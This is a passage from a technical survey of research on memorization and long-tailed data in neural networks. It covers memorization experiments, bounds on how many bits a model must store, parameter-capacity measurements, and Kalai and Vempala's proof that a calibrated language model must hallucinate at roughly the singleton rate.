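Here P(y|x) is the probability the model gives the example's label, L is its loss on that example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters. The score approximates how fast P would fall if the example counted slightly less in training. Its derivation assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, so Zheng and Jiang also tested the score on CIFAR-10 images. Removing the highest-scoring images reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments.

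The same happened on all three language tasks. On SST-2, removing the top 30% of examples lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The difference is small, about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences.

The memorized sentences tended to be atypical. Among the 10% of negative reviews with the highest memorization scores, an average of 35.8% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23.2% for all negative reviews and 14.9% for the 10% with the lowest scores. One of the highest-scoring SNLI examples required the model to infer that a man listening to his iPod is listening to an mp3 player. That pair of terms occurred only once in the training data, which makes it close to a singleton in the theorem's sense.

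In a different test on Yahoo! Answers, Becker and colleagues applied their penalty on memorization to RoBERTa, another pretrained language model. The penalty reduced memorization in every layer but did not improve test accuracy.

### New combinations of rare items

In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge study whether memorization helps models handle new combinations of rare items, first in theory and then with small networks.

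The theorem concerns a linear model. Each example contains a few features from a very long list, and the features' frequencies follow a power law. An example's label is the sum of its features' contributions. There are more features than training examples. The learner chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that best fit the training data.

Suppose a rare feature occurs in one training example, alongside only common features. Other examples determine what the common features contribute, so subtracting those contributions from the label leaves the rare feature's contribution. Zhou, Ma and Ge prove that without noise in the labels, the learner recovers nearly all the features that appear in training. It can then predict the label of any combination of them. With noise of variance σ², a combination of t features seen once each has an expected squared error of about tσ²,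 up to logarithmic factors. A feature that never appeared gets a weight of zero, so its contribution remains as error. Composition therefore makes singletons more useful but does not reduce the lower bound on error from unseen features.

Zhou, Ma and Ge then trained small networks to add up three handwritten digits. In training, zeros appeared 77,435 times, eights appeared 955 times, and nines appeared least often. Every test example contained a nine, and most were combinations absent from training. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, while a network that mixed the three images from its first layer did much worse.

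Another test used ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Each character stood for a digit and appeared in exactly one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters. Some networks were trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization.

| How the network combines the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
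|---|---|---|
| Adds three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorized singletons thus helped on new combinations, but only in networks that kept the images apart at first. Weight decay also affects everything else a network learns, so the right-hand column does not isolate the effect of memorization. Zhou, Ma and Ge add that memorization can hurt composition when a rare feature has a wrong label or occurs by chance alongside an unrelated one.

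### Duplicates, wrong labels and larger models

Some of the benefit of memorization on CIFAR-100 comes from flaws in the dataset, whose test set contains near-copies of training images. Becker and colleagues repeated their experiment on ciFAIR-100, which replaces the duplicates with new images, and found that suppressing memorization did less harm. Duplicates cannot explain all of Feldman and Zhang's pairs, since most of the pairs with weaker influence were not copies. Moreover, exact repeats are normal for factual questions.

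Removing memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did. If networks mostly memorized mislabeled examples, accuracy should have risen. This result is an average over the whole group, so some of the memorized examples may still have done harm. Usynin and colleagues point out that a high memorization score does not distinguish a useful example from a useless or mislabeled one. Li and colleagues warn that with enough wrong labels, memorization can make a model worse. Becker and colleagues saw this when they deliberately mislabeled 10% of ImageNet's training images. Their penalty mainly stopped the network from fitting the wrong labels, and test accuracy improved.

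*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) applied Feldman and Zhang's estimator to networks of many sizes, using 400 random subsets of the training data for each. On CIFAR-100, the average memorization score rose up to a depth of 20 layers and then fell slightly as depth increased to 110. On ImageNet, it rose throughout. Both patterns follow from how the score is defined, as accuracy on examples included in training minus accuracy on the same examples when they are left out. Once a network fits all its training labels, the first accuracy stays at 100%, but the second can still improve, which lowers the score. The ImageNet networks had not reached that point.

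The decline on CIFAR-100 is compatible with Feldman's theorem because a larger network infers more of the labels and has fewer left to memorize. A network cannot infer arbitrary facts this way. If each fact has k equally likely answers, expected accuracy on left-out facts stays at 1/k, so a network that fits all its training facts has an average memorization score of 1−1/k at any size.

The trend is different when memorization is defined as reproducing training text word for word, given the words that precede it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the share of training text that models in the GPT-Neo family could reproduce this way rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

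Lukasik and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation reduced memorization and improved accuracy at the same time. The reduction came mostly from examples that larger networks memorize more, which prominently include ambiguous and mislabeled images. Feldman's theorem assigns little or no added error to ignoring a label that the other examples contradict, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that memorization was unnecessary.

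Becker and colleagues question Feldman's memorization score. On CIFAR-100, it had a correlation of only 0.08 with their own measure, which uses random labels. They argue that the score instead measures whether a network can generalize to an image from the rest of the data. This description is fair, but the same property makes the score relevant to the theorem, since memorizing a label improves accuracy only where the network could not have inferred it.

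### Why these losses are not error floors

For image and text classification, the experiments give good evidence that some memorized examples improve accuracy on similar new ones. They give weaker evidence about how much of the memorization is useful, and they do not measure a lower bound on errors in factual recall. The accuracy lost by removing examples corresponds to the avoidable part of the error in Feldman's theorem, not to the lower bound.

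Feldman and Zhang's network got about 24% of the CIFAR-100 test images wrong before any examples were removed. That error rate is not a lower bound either, because a better network can get some of those images right with the same training data. By contrast, no network can work out a stranger's birthday from training data that doesn't include it.

The share of memorized images is not a singleton rate either. Nobody can count the subpopulations with a single representative without knowing what the subpopulations are. The 32% on ImageNet also depends on the network and the threshold, as well as on the data, and may include items that appear twice, since these can reach an estimated score of 0.3.

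The Omniglot test comes closest to factual recall, because nothing about a character reveals which digit it stands for. But its test examples used only characters that had appeared in training. To measure a lower bound on errors, an experiment would also have to test the network on characters it had never seen and count how often it guessed wrong.

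## How much a model must store, and where size does matter

A learner that fits its singletons has to store them. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) show that, for the tasks they study, a model that is nearly as accurate as possible must retain almost everything about a large share of its training examples, including details that don't help prediction. Their lower bound is in bits, so unlike the missing mass, it limits how small a model can be.

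### Predicting the next bit

One of their tasks is a simplified version of language modeling. There are N sources, each with a reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the source's identifier, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Noise flips each bit, including the label, with probability δ/2. After training on n such examples, the learner gets a new beginning from one of the sources and must predict the next bit.

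Earlier bits of a random string don't help predict later ones, so each bit is an arbitrary fact. A learner that has seen one example from the source can look up the answer if that example is long enough, which happens about half the time. Otherwise it has to guess, and it will be wrong half the time. Without noise, its lowest possible error on such a source is therefore about 25%.

The learner must produce its model before it finds out where the test string will stop. It might need any stored bit, so it cannot safely drop any.

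To turn this into a number, take the case without noise and suppose you want to reconstruct a training example from the model alone. You ask the model for the first bit, then give it the correct first bit and ask for the second, and so on to the end. If the model is wrong with probability γ at each step, then by Fano's inequality your remaining uncertainty is at most h(γ) bits per position, where

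h(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1−γ) log₂(1−γ).

An example has (d+1)/2 bits on average, counting the label. The model must therefore contain at least (d+1)/2 × (1−h(γ)) bits of information about the example. This bound approaches the full (d+1)/2 bits as γ goes to zero.

### From one example to a whole training set

A real training set mixes singletons with sources that appear several times. Brown and colleagues handle this with a reduction, in which they take any learner that does well on the full task and give it a set of singletons padded with invented examples from other sources. Because the sources are independent, the learner behaves the same on the singletons as it would with real data. A learner that does well on the full task therefore also does well on singletons alone, so the bound above applies to it.

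The cost of error carries over too. A test question concerns a singleton with probability τ₁μ₁n, where τ₁ is the cost per singleton from Feldman's theorem and μ₁ is the expected singleton rate. If the learner's total error exceeds the optimum by ε, its excess error on singletons is at most ε/(τ₁μ₁n). The final bound is

irrelevant information retained ≥ μ₁n · (d+1)/2 · [h(δ/2) − h(2ε / (τ₁μ₁n(1−δ)²))] − n log₂ N.

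The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the model reveals about the training data to someone who already has all the reference strings. That person doesn't need the model to make predictions, so anything more it reveals is irrelevant to the task, and most of it is noise.

With a million equally common sources, a million examples, strings of 1,000 bits and noise that flips one bit in ten, about 368,000 examples are singletons, with 184 million bits between them. An optimal learner must retain all of those bits, and the formula implies that at least 66 million of them are irrelevant. If the learner's error is 0.1 percentage points above the optimum, this minimum drops to 53 million. At one percentage point above, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The theorem is therefore strong only for learners very close to the best possible accuracy.

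### Why useless details stay in the model

A learner that sees only one copy of a string cannot tell which tenth of the bits the noise flipped. If it drops a bit at random, it loses a correct one nine times out of ten. With several copies, it could take a majority vote at each position and discard the noise.

The paper's other main task shows the same effect of irrelevant features. Each example is a list of d bits, and the learner must name the cluster it came from. Each cluster has fixed values at a small number of positions, growing roughly as √d, and random bits elsewhere. One example doesn't reveal which positions are fixed, so the learner has to keep information about nearly all d positions. With about log d examples from a cluster, the learner can identify the fixed positions because their values never change, and a short list of them is enough to recognize new members. The model can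 then shrink from the order of nd bits to the order of n log(n/ε) log d.

Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data from this task, then attacked the trained models using only queries. The attacks recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits on average. In long-tailed data, near-optimal learners also store whole examples that will almost certainly never matter, for the same reason that Feldman's learner must fit outliers.

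These tasks are artificial. Brown and colleagues concede that assuming independence between subpopulations significantly simplifies language or images, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. Their bound also depends on singletons. If the number of examples grows from N to about N log N while the sources stay equally common, hardly any singletons remain and the bound disappears.

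Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, found that the need to memorize fades more gradually than that. The reason is that a model can get information about a new test point only from the training examples. If each example is only weakly correlated with the test point, most of what the model takes from it is useless, so the model must store many bits to get one useful bit. More examples strengthen the correlation and reduce the number of bits the model must store for each useful one.

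How fast the storage requirement falls with more examples depends on the task. For clusters of points scattered around an unknown center in d dimensions, the irrelevant information that an accurate learner must retain is of order d/n, where n is now the number of examples from the cluster. For the clusters with fixed positions that Brown and colleagues used, it is of order d/2²ⁿ. Going from one example to three cuts the requirement about threefold in the first task and sixteenfold in the second. Feldman and colleagues give simple algorithms that come close to both bounds. For the scattered points, the algorithm averages the examples and keeps only about d/n of the coordinates.

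They then add up the requirement over a mixture of k clusters. A singleton is the extreme case of an example with few others like it. With about k log k examples, almost no singletons remain, but most clusters still have only about log k examples each. A learner must still memorize a total of order kd/log k, up to logarithmic factors.

Averaging doesn't help a learner with a birthday, because ten correct statements of it all give the same date, and the learner needs every bit of that date to answer. Those bits do not count as irrelevant information in these theorems, because they describe the world rather than the sample. They still take up space, so the next question is how much space a language model has.

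### Measured capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store by training them from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The employer determines the city of work, and the other attributes are random. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, a university one of 300 and an employer one of 263. Together with the name, these attributes come to about 50 bits per person, so the largest dataset, with 20 million people, holds roughly a billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li used a trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

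The models stored about 2 bits per parameter across different sizes, depths, widths and kinds of data. Reaching that ratio took 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures it fell to 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li count every appearance of a fact during training as an exposure, whatever its wording. Architecture made little difference at 1,000 exposures. At 100, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral models, and Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to one type of layer.

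Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, so the stored facts filled a quarter of the available memory. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, capacity depended mostly on the total number of parameters. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity fell by only a factor of 1.3.

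Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by a different method. They trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement on the training data must come from memorization. The higher the probability a model assigns to a sequence, the fewer bits are needed to encode it, and they measured memorization by the bits saved. As they enlarged the dataset, the total rose and then leveled off at the model's capacity. Over models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, an increase of only 9%.

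The two ratios measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of compression, including partial knowledge of a sequence, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had to learn from English sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure is probably the better guide to factual recall.

More recent measurements fall in a similar range. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. On the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter of random sequences. This is a lower bound, since the highest reading came from the largest dataset tested, and a larger one might have given more. On several smaller models, the largest dataset gave a reading of zero. Those adapters learned the general statistics of the random tokens, but the 16,000 training steps allowed were too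 few for them to learn any single sequence well enough to count.

### A billion birthdays

A birthday without the year is one of 365 dates, or about 8.5 bits. A billion of them take 8.5 billion bits, which at 2 bits per parameter requires about 4.3 billion parameters. The requirement rises steeply under less favorable training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Extrapolating from their ratios gives the following:

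| Exposures per fact | Other text in training | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a billion birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 2 | 4.3 billion |
| 100 | None | 1 | 8.5 billion |
| 1,000 | Seven-eighths junk | 0.77 | 11 billion |
| 100 | Seven-eighths junk, with useful text marked | 0.5 | 17 billion |
| 100 | Seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 170 billion |

In the fourth row, a special token precedes all the useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting a web domain such as wikipedia.org at the start of each page. The models learned on their own to favor the marked text, which cut the capacity loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

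These figures leave out the storage needed to identify the people. A lookup program can in principle return the right date for everyone it has stored without recording who they are, provided that it may return arbitrary dates for everyone else. If it must instead abstain for people it has not stored, and wrongly answer for at most 1% of them, it needs at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, extra bits per stored person. At 2 bits per parameter, the total is then about 7.6 billion parameters.

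A model with too little capacity makes errors even on facts it has seen. Suppose each fact has k equally likely answers and the model has b bits available per fact. Fano's inequality then requires its error rate e on those facts to satisfy

b ≥ log₂ k − h(e) − e log₂(k−1).

To compare the two limits, we consider a billion training examples drawn from a billion equally common people. About 632 million people appear at least once, and 368 million never do. We assume the model makes enough passes over the data to store 2 bits per parameter, and that test questions are spread evenly over all billion people.

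| Parameters | Lowest error on people seen | Lowest error on people never seen | Lowest error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 51% | 99.7% | 69% |
| 2 billion | 18% | 99.7% | 48% |
| 2.7 billion | 0% | 99.7% | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0% | 99.7% | 37% |

Up to 2.7 billion parameters, a larger model lowers the minimum error because it can store more of its training data. Beyond that size, the minimum stays at 37%, the floor set by the missing mass, and only new data can lower it. In long-tailed data, a small model would do better than this table indicates because it could use its capacity for the people who appear most often.

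Whether storage limits a large model in practice depends on which facts you count. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, which they put at under 14 billion bits. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). The two estimates are compatible because they cover different content and assume different numbers of exposures. The second suggests that even very large models may lack room for some rare facts.

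The raw text is far too large for a model to store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits per token. In their experiments on real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew further, the models memorized specific passages less and relied more on general patterns.

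### Why one exposure is often too few

The look-up table from the simple floor stores a fact perfectly after one sighting. Gradient training, which all current language models use, instead changes the parameters slightly at each step to make the text just processed more probable. After one step, the correct birthday may be somewhat more probable but still far less probable than many wrong ones. Later steps on other text change the same parameters again. Feldman and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Jagielski and others in which models eventually forgot specific examples as they trained on more data.

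In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored half as much after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000, and a singleton gets only one exposure in a single pass through the data. Junk text made the shortage of exposures much worse. Compared with models given 100 exposures and no junk, models trained with junk stored 20 times less at 100 exposures, 3 times less at 300 and 1.3 times less at 1,000. The web text used for pretraining is closer to the data with junk than to the data without it. The experiments don't establish how often a model retains a fact after exactly one exposure, which may depend on the model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a 2024 comparison in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion.

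In the earlier example of 1,000 draws from 1,000 birthdays, a perfect memorizer has an error rate of 36.7%. If a model trained in one pass retains everything except the singletons, of which there are about 368, its error rate is 73.4%. If it also retains half of the singletons, the rate is 55%. The missing mass is the same in all three cases. The extra error is the avoidable kind in Feldman's theorem, and more passes over the data can reduce it because the model sees each singleton again in every pass.

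### Rewording a rare document

Paraphrasing also adds exposures. For one of their datasets, Allen-Zhu and Li had the language model LLaMA 2 write each person's biography 40 times, so 25 passes over the text gave 1,000 exposures. In their main dataset, a program assembled a new biography at each exposure from 50 sentence templates per attribute, with the sentences in random order. A third dataset repeated one fixed wording per person. They report the ratio of 2 bits per parameter across all their data settings, so with enough exposures, varied wording seems to matter little for total capacity. After some further training, the models could also answer direct questions about the facts, not just reproduce the training sentences.

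This is good evidence that a model can learn facts from machine-written paraphrases. It is weaker evidence about a single rare page in a large body of ordinary text, because everyone in these datasets had the same number of exposures. The junk experiments suggest that such a page would need many rewrites, or a marker of its quality, before a model learned it reliably.

Paraphrasing training examples doesn't help a model answer questions about people who never appear in them, and it distorts the usual estimate of how often such questions will come up. If a developer replaces each of the 1,000 birthday examples with 40 paraphrases, the new training set has 40,000 examples and no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. Yet 36.8% of future questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. The estimate fails because it assumes independent draws, and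 40 versions of one statement are a single draw. To use the singleton rate, a developer has to count singletons before paraphrasing or count all paraphrases of an example as one.

A paraphrasing model might also add a birthday that the original page left out. If the date came from its own training data, the developer has in effect collected more data, and the missing mass falls. If the model made the date up, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the new model may memorize the error.

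## Kalai and Vempala: why a calibrated language model must hallucinate

The simple error floor applies to a learner that has to answer every question. A language model that writes freely can choose what to state, so it could avoid all false statements by repeating true ones from its training data. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must still hallucinate, or produce plausible false statements, at a rate close to or above the singleton rate. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities with which it makes statements match how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

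Calibrated language models hallucinate because of a conflict between predicting text and generating it. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. If people often write such posts, a good predictor has to assign probability to more of them, including posts about lunches that don't appear in its training data. This is useful in a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But when a program generates a whole post from the same probabilities, the person, food, place and day will almost never match a real lunch.

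### Factoids, facts and falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala use the word factoid for an arbitrary piece of information that may be true or false. Each document contains at most one factoid, although many documents may express the same one in different words. The training data are n documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and none of them contains a falsehood. The model then generates documents of its own without a prompt. (Kalai and other co-authors later added prompts and abstention.)

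In a running example, 2,000 people each eat one lunch a day for 1,000 days. With 1,000 possible foods and 1,000 possible places, there are 2 trillion possible claims about who ate what, where and when, and 2 million of them are true. The training data are a million reports of these lunches. Some lunches get many reports and others get none, and the reports cover only 500,000 different lunches.

A factoid counts as true in this model if the training distribution gives it a probability above zero. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this leaves no independent notion of truth. A language model trained on samples from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were correct. According to Kalai and Vempala, a separate definition of truth would complicate the notation without changing the results.

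The theorem needs two further assumptions. One is sparsity, which means there are far more falsehoods than facts. Formally, the number of facts is at most e^(−s) times the number of falsehoods. In the lunch example, e^(−s) is about one in a million, so s is about 13.8.

The other assumption, regularity, is that the factoids are arbitrary. Given the training data, every unseen factoid must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future documents. This holds, for example, if someone picks the true factoids at random from all possible ones and then assigns them power-law frequencies in random order. Even a learner that knew about this process would have no way to tell which unseen factoids are true.

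Lunches satisfy regularity only approximately. Once you know what someone ate on Tuesday, all other factoids about that lunch are false, so unseen factoids are not all equally likely. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version in which an unseen factoid may be up to r times as likely as the average one. A million reports can cover at most half of the 2 million lunches, which keeps r at 2 or below here. But r can be much higher if many people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can then infer lunches that nobody reported. The bound becomes correspondingly weaker as r increases.

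### Calibration over statements

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to models that generate text. Let g(y) be the probability that the model generates factoid y, and let p(y) be the probability that a document from the training distribution states it. The model is calibrated if, for every value z, the factoids with g(y) = z have an average p(y) of z.

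Suppose a model generates each of 1,000 factoids with probability one in a million. Calibration requires that they also appear in documents from the training distribution with an average probability of one in a million. That average could come from 100 facts that each appear in ten of every million documents and 900 falsehoods that never appear. A calibrated model can therefore produce falsehoods if it cannot tell them from the facts.

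Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, explain calibration slightly differently, as a match between the probability a model gives to a group of statements and the proportion of them that are true. Kalai and Vempala's definition requires the probability to match how often the statements occur. In the example above, 10% of the factoids are true, but calibration requires the model to generate each one only once in a million documents.

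Calibration is a weak requirement. A model that picks uniformly among all 2 trillion lunch claims is perfectly calibrated, although almost everything it generates is false. A model whose output follows the training distribution exactly is also calibrated, and it never hallucinates.

The definition concerns factoids rather than words or tokens because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. These are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produce gibberish, which rarely contains a claim that could be false.

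Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from this condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its simplest form it is

miscalibration = ½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)|,

where each group B contains all the factoids to which the model gives one particular probability, and p(B) and g(B) are the total probabilities of the group. In practice, hardly any two factoids may have exactly the same probability. The theorem therefore sorts factoids with similar probabilities into b bins, each with roughly the same share of the model's output. It replaces p by its average within each bin and measures the total variation distance between the result and g. The bound holds for any number of bins fixed in advance.

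Kalai and Vempala base their theorem on calibration, even though pretraining minimizes log-loss, because a model can have a low log-loss and still rarely hallucinate. Their example is a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes like some model that hallucinates. It hallucinates in fewer than 1% of its outputs, yet its log-loss per document is at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, higher than that of the model it imitates. This difference is small compared with the information in a long document. The miscalibration of the "yay" model, however, is close to 1 if most training documents contain a factoid. Kalai and Vempala suggest Feldman's theorem as a starting point for a bound based on accuracy.

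### The bound

For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 1−δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The hallucination rate is the probability that a document the model generates contains a false factoid. The term 3e^(−s)/δ accounts for made-up factoids that happen to be true and for a small effect of the binning. The last term accounts for the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass.

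The probability δ that the bound fails accounts for randomness both in which factoids are true and how common they are, and in which documents end up in the training data.

Suppose 400,000 of the million lunch reports describe a lunch that no other report mentions, so the singleton rate is 0.40. Let the model's miscalibration be 0.05, and set δ to 0.01 for 99% confidence. For simplicity, we assume exact regularity.

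| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.4000 |
| Miscalibration | −0.0500 |
| 3e^(−s)/δ, with one fact per million falsehoods | −0.0003 |
| √(6 ln(6/δ)/n), with a million documents | −0.0062 |
| Lower bound on the hallucination rate | 0.3435 |

At least 34% of the documents the model generates must therefore contain a falsehood. Setting r to 2, as in the lunch example, doubles the 0.0003 term but leaves the bound at 34%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% lowers the bound only to 34.0%. As Miao and Kearns observe, the last two terms are negligible for realistic amounts of data, so the singleton rate and the miscalibration essentially determine the bound. The last term matters for small datasets. With 10,000 documents and the same singleton rate, it grows to 0.062 and the bound drops to about 29%.

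These numbers depend on the assumption that unseen factoids have equal expected frequencies. If we assume only that they are equally likely to be true, the third term becomes 3ne^(−s)/δ. In the example this is 300, which makes the bound useless. The term would return to 0.0003 only if falsehoods outnumbered facts by a trillion to one.

Das and Srivastava found a bound that needs only the weaker assumption and does not worsen as n grows. But the bound divides the missing mass by K+1, where K is the maximum number of facts. With 2 million facts, a missing mass of 0.40 adds only 0.0000002 to the bound, so any noticeable miscalibration would cancel it.

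### How the proof works

In reality the facts come first and the training data afterwards. For the proof, Kalai and Vempala imagine drawing the training data first and then drawing the facts from all the possibilities compatible with those data. Both orders give the same joint probabilities for facts and training data. In the imagined order, the training data determine the model's probabilities g before the truth of any unseen factoid is decided. The proof of the simple floor relied on the same independence between a learner's answer and the correct one.

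Let U be the set of unseen factoids, so that p(U) is the missing mass. Suppose first that the model is perfectly calibrated and never gives a seen and an unseen factoid the same probability. Then each group B of factoids with equal g is either all seen or all unseen, and calibration makes g(B) = p(B). Summing over the unseen groups gives g(U) = p(U), so the model must produce unseen factoids as often as future documents from the training distribution would. If the model is miscalibrated, g(U) can fall below p(U) by at most the amount of miscalibration, because that amount is a total variation distance, which limits how much two distributions can differ on any set.

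A bin may also contain both seen and unseen factoids. Calibration fixes only the bin's total, so the model may give the unseen factoids less probability than they have in the training distribution. Suppose a bin has a seen factoids and u unseen ones, and the unseen ones have a total probability of P in the training distribution. When the model spreads the bin's total evenly, it gives the unseen factoids at least Pu/(a+u). The shortfall from P is at most Pa/(a+u), which is less than a × P/u, the number of seen factoids times the average probability of an unseen one.

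By regularity, an unseen factoid has an expected probability of at most 1/|U|, where |U| is the number of unseen factoids. Adding up the bins gives an expected loss of at most the number of seen factoids divided by |U|. In the lunch example this bound is 500,000 divided by 2 trillion, or one in four million.

So far the proof has shown that the model produces unseen factoids at about the missing-mass rate. Almost all of these are false, because at most one in a million unseen factoids is true and the model has no information about which. Each unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, so the expected probability that the model puts on unseen facts is at most e^(−s), whether it spreads its probability evenly over all unseen factoids or concentrates it on a few.

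Kalai and Vempala add the losses from shared bins and from lucky guesses to get an expected total of at most 2e^(−s). Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average. Here it implies that the total exceeds 3e^(−s)/δ with probability at most 2δ/3.

The last step replaces the missing mass with the singleton rate. With probability at least 1 − δ/3, the missing mass is at most √(6 ln(6/δ)/n) below the singleton rate. For a million documents and 99% confidence in the whole bound, this margin is 0.6 percentage points. It is this small because Kalai and Vempala used inequalities from McAllester and Ortiz and from Berend and Kontorovich, which are sharper than McAllester and Schapire's.

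Like the proof of the simple floor, this proof does not depend on the model's architecture or size. It applies both to models that predict one token at a time and to models that produce whole documents at once. Kalai and Vempala point out that any distribution over documents is mathematically equivalent to a set of next-token probabilities. Generating text token by token may still cause errors for computational reasons, but it does not create this floor.

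### Models with and without hallucinations

A model that picks a training document at random and repeats it never hallucinates. But it gives zero probability to all unseen factoids, which will make up about 40% of future lunch reports. Its miscalibration is therefore at least about 0.40, which is enough to cancel the singleton rate in the bound. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that such a model fails at the basic goal of pretraining, density estimation, which means approximating the distribution that the training data came from.

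Kalai and Vempala also construct a model that is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates about as rarely as the bound allows. It stores every fact in the training data and computes the singleton rate. With probability equal to that rate, it picks an unseen factoid uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks a stored fact, also uniformly at random.

In the lunch example, the constructed model makes something up 40% of the time. It assigns a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹³ to each of the roughly 2 trillion unseen claims and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to each of the 500,000 stored facts. The stored facts account for about 60% of future reports, so their average frequency is close to the 1.2 per million that the model assigns. With 99% confidence, the model's miscalibration is at most 0.0073. Its exact hallucination rate is at most 0.40 and less than one in a million below that.

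This construction proves that the lower bound cannot be much higher than the singleton rate without further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the construction is neither efficient nor a good language model. For instance, it mentions the most widely reported lunch no more often than a lunch that appeared in a single report.

If the constructed model has a hallucination rate of 0.35 instead of 0.40, its miscalibration is about 0.05. The bound of 0.34 in the worked example is therefore within about 0.01 of the best possible.

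| Model | Hallucination rate | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats random training documents | 0 | At least about 0.40 |
| Makes up 35% of its statements | 0.35 | About 0.05 |
| Makes up 40% of its statements | 0.40 | Below 0.01 |
| Picks uniformly among all factoids | Almost 1 | 0 |

This table omits the model that exactly follows the training distribution because no algorithm can find it from a million reports except by extraordinary luck, which the theorem includes in the failure probability δ. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues likewise write that matching the distribution would take a prohibitive amount of training data.

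### What singletons do and do not measure

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues summarize the 2024 result with an example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The birthdays a model gets wrong need not be the ones it saw once.

The theorem allows a model to get every singleton right. Kalai and Vempala's constructed model stores all 400,000 singletons in the lunch example and reproduces them correctly. All its falsehoods are claims that appear nowhere in the training data. Singletons enter the bound only through the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. A real model may well get singletons wrong, but those errors are avoidable and add to the minimum set by the theorem.

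Training a model more thoroughly on its singletons can eliminate errors about those facts, but it doesn't lower the bound. Deleting the singletons from the training data doesn't lower it either, and leaves the model with fewer facts to draw on. The theorem covers every algorithm, including one that starts by discarding the singletons, so the bound based on the original count still applies. Collecting more documents helps if it reduces the missing mass.

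The 20% must also be a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. In the lunch example, 80% of the distinct facts are singletons, and using that figure instead of the singleton rate would double the lower bound.

### Lunch reports and article references

Kalai and Vempala apply the bound to posts about who ate what, when, where and why, which language models often make up. If half of these posts appeared exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the posts of this kind that it generates.

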